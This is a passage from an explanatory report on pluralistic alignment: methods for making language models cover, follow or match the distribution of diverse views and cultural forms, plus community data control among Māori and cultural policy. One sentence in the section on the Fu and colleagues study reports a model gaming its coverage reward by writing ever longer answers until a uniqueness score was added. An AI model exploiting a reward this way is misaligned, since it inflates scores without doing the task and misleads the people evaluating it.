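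Sorensen and colleagues point out other difficulties. Overton pluralism can give a poorly supported view too much weight, and steering by a broad label such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population. The shares of the three ceremonies, for example, would be very different for the city, the country and the world. For many open-ended requests, nobody knows the right proportions.

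### Rewarding a model for covering more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several views without being asked to. They started with a collection of everyday situations, each paired with at least five views written by language models. People had reviewed the original collection. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 16,000 example answers that listed several views and then summarized them.

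In the next stage, the model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program scored them. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Most of the score came from coverage, the share of the reference views that an answer included. A smaller part came from uniqueness, the share of the listed views that differed from one another, and the rest came from correct formatting. For example, an answer might list four views for a question with five reference views. If three of the four each match a different reference view, the answer's coverage is 60 percent. If two of the four say nearly the same thing, its uniqueness is 75 percent.

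The program matched each listed view with at most one reference view, so a vague sentence could not count more than once. The uniqueness score was also necessary because, without it, the model raised its coverage score by writing longer and longer answers.

Fu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 new situations from the same collection and used software to estimate whether each answer expressed each reference view. They also tested the models on a separate benchmark of social and political questions, where another language model scored how well the answers represented different views.

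| Model | Told to give many views? | Same collection (maximum 100) | Separate benchmark (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | Yes | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | No | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly improved Qwen3-8B on both tests, but its lead over the much larger GPT-5.4 disappeared on the separate benchmark. Part of that lead therefore probably came from learning how views are phrased in the collection. A developer with access to a strong model could get similar coverage with an instruction.

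Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection of reference views may lean toward the values of majority groups, because a language model generated it. The training gives no coverage reward for views missing from the collection, so it does little to teach the model any minority views that the collection omits.

### What ordinary preference data hides

Besides naming a country or group in the prompt, developers can steer a model by training it on the preferences of particular groups. The main practical difficulty, described in *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), is that there may be many groups and there is usually little preference data for each.

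Ordinary preference data rarely shows how groups differ. In HH, a widely used dataset of 169,352 comparisons, only one person judged each prompt, so the data can't show where two people would have picked different answers. The dataset also does not identify who made each choice.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links each rating of a model's answer to a profile of the person who gave it. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, many of which involved values or controversial issues, and rated up to four models' answers to their opening message. The dataset is broader than most, but it doesn't represent the world because all the participants were English-speaking online workers.

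The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model placed seven ranks lower among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model placed seven ranks higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, because rankings also varied considerably between random groups of 100 people.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 white participants from the US sample chose, the average rating across the whole sample was higher than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the choice that left non-white participants worse off. No model suited most people. Even the most popular one in the US sample was the top choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared among the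 four answers.

A dataset drawn from many kinds of people can still fail to show what they want if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, their choices cannot reveal this difference.

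To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among a standard Llama reply, two replies that expressed opposite values, and a balanced one. Most of these values came from the two scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's scores.

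That figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the standard Llama reply. The analysis also compared what people picked from a prepared list with what models wrote freely. The narrow range of the models' replies is still a problem for anyone collecting preferences. On average, four replies sampled separately from one model included a traditional reply only 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time.

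Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent. The approach resembles verbalized sampling, but Zhang and colleagues checked whether the replies included the values that were usually missing, not just whether they differed.

### Training toward a named value

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether better candidate replies make a model easier to steer. For opening prompts from PRISM, GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values. They trained two Llama models toward each of four values on these choices, and GPT-4o compared the trained models' replies with those of the original models.

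When the candidates were sampled separately, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models won close to half of the comparisons, about what chance would produce. When one model wrote the candidates together, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent. Asking one model for responses with different values therefore worked much better than sampling from different developers' models.

GPT-4o both chose the training examples and judged the results, so a high win rate shows that the replies fit what GPT-4o classifies as traditional values. People who hold those values might judge the replies differently. GPT-4o matched hand labels 86 percent of the time for traditional versus secular values and 78 percent for survival versus self-expression. The difference in win rate between the two kinds of candidates is more reliable than the win rates themselves, because the same judge scored both.

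Zhang and colleagues used the same method of generating candidate replies to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, and 66 percent are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, which lets researchers see how people disagree. However, the training experiment used PRISM prompts, so it does not show how well models learn from the new dataset.

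### Combining models of different communities

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) gives each community its own small model. Its six small models are copies of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on news and social media from the political left, center and right. Each one comments on the user's request, and a larger model uses the comments in a way that depends on the goal.

For Overton pluralism, the larger model summarizes all the comments. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user named and bases its answer on that comment. For distributional pluralism, it estimates the probability of each possible answer once for every comment. The system then averages these estimates, weighting each community by, for example, its share of the population.

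Suppose two communities make up 80 and 20 percent of a population. The larger model gives "yes" a probability of 10 percent when given the bigger community's comment and 90 percent when given the smaller one's. The average weighted by population is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90, or 26 percent. Using only the bigger community's comment would give 10 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested steering by asking models for the most common answer among Americans of a particular party, religion, income or other characteristic. ChatGPT alone was right 53.1 percent of the time, and the combined system 56.4 percent. With Llama 2 13B, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 50.8 percent. The improvement was largest for political parties, the kind of group the six small models represented best.

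The distributional test measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the system's answers and national survey results. This distance is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and grows as they diverge. ChatGPT's average distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Across the models tested, the improvement was largest for the United States, at 25.8 percent, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3 percent. With the base version of Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers rose slightly, from 0.274 to 0.296.

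Feng and colleagues attribute this pattern to the small models being trained mostly on American and Western text. When they added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance for Nigeria and Kenya fell by an average of 6.7 percent. A similar model for Asia reduced it by 5.2 percent for Japan and India. These results are direct evidence that developers can improve a model's match with an underrepresented population by adding material about it. But the gains were small, and a single model for all of Africa could itself flatten the differences between African cultures.

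The larger model can also leave out what the small ones contribute. On average, only about half of the community models' comments were recognizable in its final answer. Newer models may gain less from the arrangement. When Fu and colleagues rebuilt it around Qwen3-14B, it covered as many views on the 2,000 situations as GPT-5.4 did with a simple instruction, and fewer on the separate benchmark.

### Training on a population's percentages

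Methods for distributional pluralism have to reverse some of the narrowing that occurs after pretraining. Sorensen and colleagues measured this narrowing on survey questions. Gemma 7B's Jensen–Shannon distance from American answers rose from 0.36 before the later training stages to 0.52 after them, and its distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, so the tuned model was about twice as far from each population as the two were from each other.

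*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a model directly on survey percentages. In one question about federal spending on education, 53.8 percent of Americans called an increase a top priority, 34 percent called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose one of two less favorable answers. Jo rewarded the model for giving each option a probability equal to its share of the answers. Training that accepts only one correct answer would instead push the model toward the most popular option.

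The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. Jo measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability would have to move along the scale of answers and how far. The average error was 0.22 for the original model, 0.17 with the best single temperature for all questions, and 0.13 for the trained model on questions it had not seen.

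Choosing the best temperature separately for each question gave an error of 0.11, but this required knowing the real answers in advance. Unlike training, adjusting the temperature also cannot correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order.

The training partly carried over to other topics. Jo trained versions of the model on one topic at a time, such as religion or COVID-19, and tested them on the others. Training reduced the error in nearly every combination. Training on politics, for example, considerably improved the answers about trust in institutions. All the topics came from surveys of Americans, so this does not show that training on one country's answers would help with another's.

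Open-ended answers were harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read," using 100 people's answers to each. On new questions, the share of probability that the model misplaced fell from about 74 to 67 percent. After training, the model's answers still matched no person's in about 20 percent of cases, down from 30 percent.

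The game-show training also damaged the model's creative writing. The model stopped early in about one in three short stories and wrote about a girl in a village more often than before. Its jokes often lacked a punchline, though they became more varied. Training that brings a model's short answers closer to human variety can therefore make its stories less varied, at least in a model this small.

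### Whose judgments define success

The three goals describe what a model should do but not whose judgments it should match. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore also ask whether each test compares the model with a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

A model can score perfectly when its error is measured for a whole population and very poorly when it is measured for each group. In one example, a population consists of two equally large groups. Eighty percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second choose answer A, but a model predicts 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. The real and predicted totals are both 50 percent, so the model's error is zero for the whole population but 60 percentage points for each group.

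Errors about small groups are especially easy to miss. If a group makes up 5 percent of a population and a model misjudges its answers by 60 points, this adds at most 3 points to the error for the whole population. A model can also omit an answer entirely with little effect on its overall error. If it described 65 church weddings, 35 registry office weddings and no Hindu ones, only 10 percent of its replies would have to change to match the city. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately, along with results for each group and the number of people each result is based on.

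By this standard, Jo's error of 0.13 shows a fairly close match with Americans as a whole but does not measure the match with American Hindus or any other minority. Feng and colleagues' results by country are more informative, and they show that Nigeria gained little.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that specified both a goal and the people whose judgments counted. Some tested more than one combination of goal and people, which made 38 cases. Eighteen concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and four Overton pluralism. All four Overton cases used a whole population as the reference, so none tested whether a model covers the views that a particular country or subgroup considers reasonable. For the wedding request, such a test might ask Hindus from different regions which ceremonies a description of Hindu weddings should include.

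### Rewards for variety alone

Some training methods reward a model for varied answers without specifying what the variety should include. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to a request, and a classifier groups those with the same meaning. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes rely on the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. DARLING rescales this score and multiplies it by a quality score from a reward model, so an answer must be both good and different to earn a high reward.

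DARLING works well for its purpose. On a test of variety, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 5.28 distinct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.08, while training with DARLING instead gave 5.49. On AlpacaEval, a test of quality, the model won 55.2 percent of comparisons with DARLING and 48.7 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model's answers can become more varied without including any minority forms. In one example, a user asks for one place to shop online for a leather wallet. Llama 3.3 70B named Amazon all four times, while the version trained with DARLING named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. All three are well-known American or Australian brands.

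The same could happen with weddings. Descriptions of beach, barn, castle and rooftop weddings would all count as different, even if every bride wore white. Replacing one with a Hindu wedding would not raise the diversity score, because all four answers already have the maximum score.

The reward could even discourage variety in dialect. A classifier that groups answers by meaning would treat a joke in Indian English and the same joke in standard English as duplicates. The quality score could further penalize dialect answers, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models scored answers lower after software converted them to African American English.

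### Forms beyond opinions and values

The tests of Overton, steerable and distributional methods described above measured opinions, values and short everyday answers, but not dialect, story plots, pictures or music. Although Community Alignment covers five languages, its comparisons record which reply people preferred, not whether the reply used a regional form of the language.

For opinions and values, developers can make a model cover more of a given list of views, express a broad value on request, and match the survey answers of a large population more closely. The evidence is strongest where researchers already have a list of views or a large survey to train on, and much weaker for populations such as Nigeria's.

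The best evidence for dialect and images comes from steering models, with activation steering for African American English and more specific prompts for images. Prompts have been less reliable for music such as ghazals.

Sorensen and colleagues expect their definitions to also apply to images and audio. One picture can't show three kinds of wedding, but their definition of Overton pluralism allows for sets of answers, so a model could respond with a set of pictures. A distributional test could compare each ceremony's share of many generated wedding pictures with its share of real weddings. Testing either kind of pluralism would require people to recognize the ceremony from clothes, objects and gestures, whereas a survey question comes with a fixed list of answers.

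Wu and Bodhwani add that researchers need to distinguish the people in a picture from the people whose judgments count, because many raters would not notice that a picture of a Hindu wedding lacks the sacred fire.

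## What pluralistic alignment cannot do

A model could meet any of the three goals of pluralistic alignment while a minority form continued to decline. The goals apply to a model's answers, whereas a form survives only if people learn it and keep using it.

### Rare forms in proportional answers

A distributional model keeps each style at its existing share, so a rare form stays rare. Suppose 2 percent of a country's songs are in a regional style, and a model asked for "a song" returns that style 2 percent of the time. The chance that ten songs are all in other styles is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. A user would have to request 35 songs for a better than even chance of hearing the style once. Over time, drift can also eliminate a form this rare.

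Developers could make the model return the style more often. If the style made up 10 percent of songs, the chance that it would be missing from a set of ten would fall from 82 to 35 percent. If all the other styles shrank in proportion, a style that had made up 80 percent of songs would still make up 73 percent. The dominant style would lose little, while a form that disappears is hard to revive.

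But a model can't do this for every rare form. For a style to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten songs, the model would have to return it about 26 percent of the time, and only three styles could have that share at once. Mehta and colleagues argue that no system can represent all the world's music equally, partly because genres keep mixing and new ones keep appearing. Someone therefore has to decide which forms to favor and defend that choice to people whose forms get less space. Governments already make such decisions when they set broadcasting quotas, one of the cultural policies mentioned in Creatives Unite's *AI set to slash creators' revenues by up to 24% by 2028*.

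Favoring variety regardless of context can also backfire. Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which Kiden and colleagues attribute to an effort to enforce diversity whatever the user intended.

### Caricatures of groups

Steering avoids the problem of limited space, because users who name a form can get it every time. But they have to know to ask, and the model has to have learned the form. If it hasn't, it may produce an outsider's idea of the group.

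*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared language models' portrayals of 16 demographic identities with answers from 3,200 people in the United States. Some participants answered questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then prompted four models to answer from each group's perspective, collected 100 answers per question, and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

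The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations. Each count combines six similarity measures and four models, and the last column also combines two questions.

| Group named in the prompt | What it is like to belong to the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
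| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it mentioned being unable to fully see pictures of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely state their identity in online text, and when a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. For instance, white people seldom mention their own race, but other people do mention that someone is white.

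All six measures use the same answers, so they are not independent tests. The highest count was for White people, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. The problem did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

The models also made the groups look more uniform than they are. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. The models' answers about being non-binary often repeated that other people ignore one's pronouns, while one participant described using both "he" and "they." Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, yet its answers still varied less than people's on three of the four measures.

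Replacing a demographic label with a name helped somewhat. Prompts that used names such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants had written. Names typical of White Americans made less difference.

Better training data might help more. Wang and colleagues expect these problems to persist in newer models trained the same way, but they tested models from 2023 and make no claim about training on text linked to its author's identity. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment record who preferred which answer, so developers could train a model on the judgments of a group's own members. To find out whether such training removes the caricature, they would have to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison with people from that group.

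Steering a model toward a minority language can also still produce that language's dominant form. Only 4.3 percent of New Zealanders speak te reo Māori, the Māori language, fluently. ChatGPT writes it well, but in the standardized form used in schools and on national television, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026). Regional forms differ in ways that are easy to miss. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) cites *tupuna* and *tipuna* for "ancestor," and *tātou* and *tātau* for "all of us." A user who wants one region's forms has to name the dialect as well as the language.

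### One voice for every opinion

*Tātou* and *tātau* mean the same thing, so a model gets no credit for using both on a test that counts distinct views. A model could present five opinions on how schools should teach Māori, all in the standard language of those schools. It would satisfy Overton pluralism without using any regional form.

Writing in a common standard is often no loss. Readers who want to compare arguments may find them easier to follow that way, and many speakers of African American English preferred an assistant that used standard English. But someone who asks for a lullaby or a voice for a navigation app cares about the form itself.

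Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato who builds Māori language tools, makes a similar point about learning in the university's *A voice for the future* (2025). He argues that young people connect more strongly with the language when they hear their own dialect, though he thinks support in another dialect is better than none. This is his professional judgment rather than an experimental result.

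Developers could reward a model for covering a range of cultural forms as well as opinions. But if it wrote each opinion in a different dialect, it might caricature the speakers and imply that each dialect has its own politics. The model could avoid imitation by quoting real speakers or linking to recordings of them.

### Who speaks for a group

Someone would then have to choose whom to quote. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the obvious groupings are crude, because a country contains many communities and a linguistic or religious community may span several countries.

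Dividing people into smaller groups describes them more accurately but leaves less data on each group. In a national survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 5 percent of the population has about 50 respondents. If half of them choose an answer, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. For a subgroup of 25, such as the women, it is about 20 points. A model trained on such figures could learn group differences that don't exist.

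A larger survey would not solve the problem if a community trusts some members' judgment more than others'. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Shedlock, a Māori interviewee, argues that information about a family or tribe belongs to the group, and that its meaning shifts when nobody in the community vouches for it. Preference datasets collect individual choices and usually count them equally. Suppose five elders in a community of 100 know a ritual well and the other 95 remember a simplified version. A vote would favor the simplified version. Letting the elders decide would preserve the detail, but could overrule younger members who want the ritual to change.

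Outsiders may not notice errors. Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, asks whether Deaf people helped build the AI tools that teach the language and whether the signs are correct (Dalton-Reedy, 2026, *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*). She considers the risk especially high in health care and in court.

Kiden and colleagues similarly concluded from their workshops that members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. But members may lack the relevant knowledge, as the Swiss evaluators did when they missed the Bavarian lederhosen.

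Developers can report who made the judgments, preserve disagreements instead of averaging them, and let a community's own institutions choose the evaluators, so developers don't have to find one spokesperson. These steps make their decisions easier to challenge, although they still choose which institutions to approach.

### When the dominant style pays

Suppose a model writes equally good job applications in standard English and in a dialect. If employers interview 30% of applicants who use standard English and 20% of those who use the dialect, most applicants will sensibly ask for standard English. Making the model better at the dialect would not change this.

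Mehta and colleagues describe how a similar incentive could affect music. Distributors may favor popular genres, which leaves musicians in other genres with fewer listeners and less income. Fewer people then pursue careers in those genres, so listeners have even less of that music to discover. Mehta and colleagues do not measure how strong this effect is.

AI could add to the financial pressure. UNESCO projects that generative AI could reduce music creators' revenues by 24 percent by 2028, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). This projection covers music as a whole, so it does not show whether musicians in minority traditions would lose more than others.

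People may also benefit from choosing the dominant style, and a pluralistic model should respect their choice. Someone who uses standard English for job applications can still write to relatives in dialect. The dialect is in more danger if standard English is the safer choice in nearly every setting.

Alignment can help where a model judges the work. Kiden and colleagues warn that if many employers screen applications with the same or similar language models, an applicant whom one model rejects could be rejected everywhere. Removing a dialect penalty from such a model would change what employers reward, at least during screening. Teachers, employers and listeners who judge the work themselves would still have their own preferences.

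### Data and models run by Māori

Some communities build their own tools instead of waiting for developers to improve general models. Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organization in New Zealand's far north, has an archive of about 1,000 hours of Māori speech recorded over more than 30 years. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material contributed with full consent, and that the contributors keep ownership.

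The archive included too few children and second-language learners, so Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and provided over 300 hours of labeled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The resulting speech recognition system is 92 percent accurate for Māori and 82 percent accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, IEEE Spectrum reports. If these figures refer to words, the system gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and nearly one in five wrong in mixed speech.

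Te Hiku shares its tools under *kaitiakitanga* licenses, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. Kukutai (2024) explains that these licenses draw on tribal protocols to set conditions for access and use. The license for its speech-processing service prohibits using the service for surveillance or tracking, or to build collections of Māori text or speech. A company therefore can't legitimately use it to gather training data for a competing model.

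Keegan's team at Waikato used a similar approach for a single dialect, Waikato-Maniapoto. They recorded a local authority on the language reading thousands of sentences, then used the recordings to train a text-to-speech model. Other *iwi*, or tribes, could use it as a template. Keegan has not released the model publicly and is discussing guardianship with three iwi, because he thinks they, rather than the university, should control it.

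He also told 1News that enough old recordings could allow people to revive a way of speaking. Under conformity, a revived form would still need a group of people who used it with one another. The current model imitates one speaker, so her habits could become the default for a dialect that many people speak in slightly different ways.

Community control does not make these projects financially independent. An unrestricted gift from Google funded the Waikato voice, and a New Zealand company donated a year of hosting and computing power. Keegan welcomed the gift but argues that speakers of Indigenous languages must build the technology themselves, because no large company will save thousands of languages.

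Many of those languages have far fewer resources than Māori, which has schools, broadcasters and a large archive. Speakers of a language with only 35,000 words of analyzed text, like the one Evans described in Papua New Guinea, could not copy Te Hiku's approach directly. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* announces a program with Microsoft and UNESCO to help Indigenous groups build and govern shared data collections. Recognition accuracy does not measure whether more people speak a language or pass on its regional forms.

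Personalized models can reduce the pull toward dominant styles for a writer who already uses a minority form, but they can't teach the form to someone who never learned it. That person needs recordings, teachers or a model built from other people's speech.

### Refusing to be modeled

Other communities object to outsiders modeling their culture at all. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig describes information as a living treasure that people should look after rather than own. She wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands because its value leaves the community when large technology companies take it. *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights* (Husband, 2026) reports similar concerns among Indigenous musicians in New Zealand and Australia about AI companies collecting their music.

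Most of these objections concern who controls a model. Te Hiku and Keegan restrict outside use but build models themselves. The case for having no model is stronger for sacred material. Mehta and colleagues recommend that developers consult communities and get consent before using sacred recordings, and that creators be able to opt out.

Tests of pluralistic alignment could penalize a developer for respecting such a refusal. Suppose a test requires songs from 20 traditions, and the community behind one of them has asked developers not to imitate its ritual songs. If a developer honors the request, its model covers 19 traditions and scores 95 percent instead of 100. The test's designers could exclude the ritual songs, but only if they knew about the request.

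Refusal also has a drawback. Suppose a language has 1,000 texts online, 300 in a regional dialect. If the region's speakers withdraw their texts, a new model will learn from the 700 standard ones and answer everyone in the standard form. If they leave the texts online, the model may learn the dialect, but a company could then sell an imitation without their consent. Community members may disagree about which is worse. A young person who lives far from other speakers might want a chatbot that can use the dialect, while an elder might object to a company providing it.

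Communities often can't enforce a refusal to share their cultural data. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (2025), Alexandra Xanthaki, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, reports that companies usually collect such data without consulting communities. She adds that people have no effective right to have it erased or kept out of a collection. Her examples include ChatGPT users who remade photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, despite his long-standing opposition to AI.

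A community can at least control where it keeps material that companies have not yet collected. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, June 2026) reports on a new Māori storage network that is independent of government sites. The network has seven locations and room for 11 petabytes, according to NBR's *Māori data finds its fortress*. Such storage can't remove copies that companies already have.

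### Public policy

Governments can require consent, fund work in minority languages and make that work easier to find, none of which a developer can do by retraining a model. The main international agreement in this area is UNESCO's 2005 Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which has 160 member states plus the European Union. In February 2026, the convention's committee recommended an additional protocol on the digital environment, according to the IFCCD (2026), an international federation of cultural organizations. The members' conference, which would have to adopt the protocol, next meets in 2027.

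The committee also postponed a revision of the convention's digital guidelines. The federation had criticized the draft for recognizing a "right to use AI" as part of artistic freedom, and wanted stronger copyright protection. That could help a musician whose recordings a company used without permission, but it may do less for a tradition that belongs to a community rather than a single author, or for a regional artist who wants to use AI.

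National governments have so far paid little attention to culture in their AI plans. Creatives Unite reports that only one of 148 AI-related goals adopted worldwide concerns culture. The same article quotes a 2025 finding by the convention's members that existing rules are inadequate for generative AI.

Policies that protect artists' incomes will not necessarily protect minority forms. Suppose a government taxes AI music services and distributes $1 million to musicians according to how often people play their songs. Musicians working in a regional style with 2 percent of plays would receive $20,000. Reserving 10 percent of the fund for them would raise that to $100,000, but officials would have to justify the extra money to other musicians.
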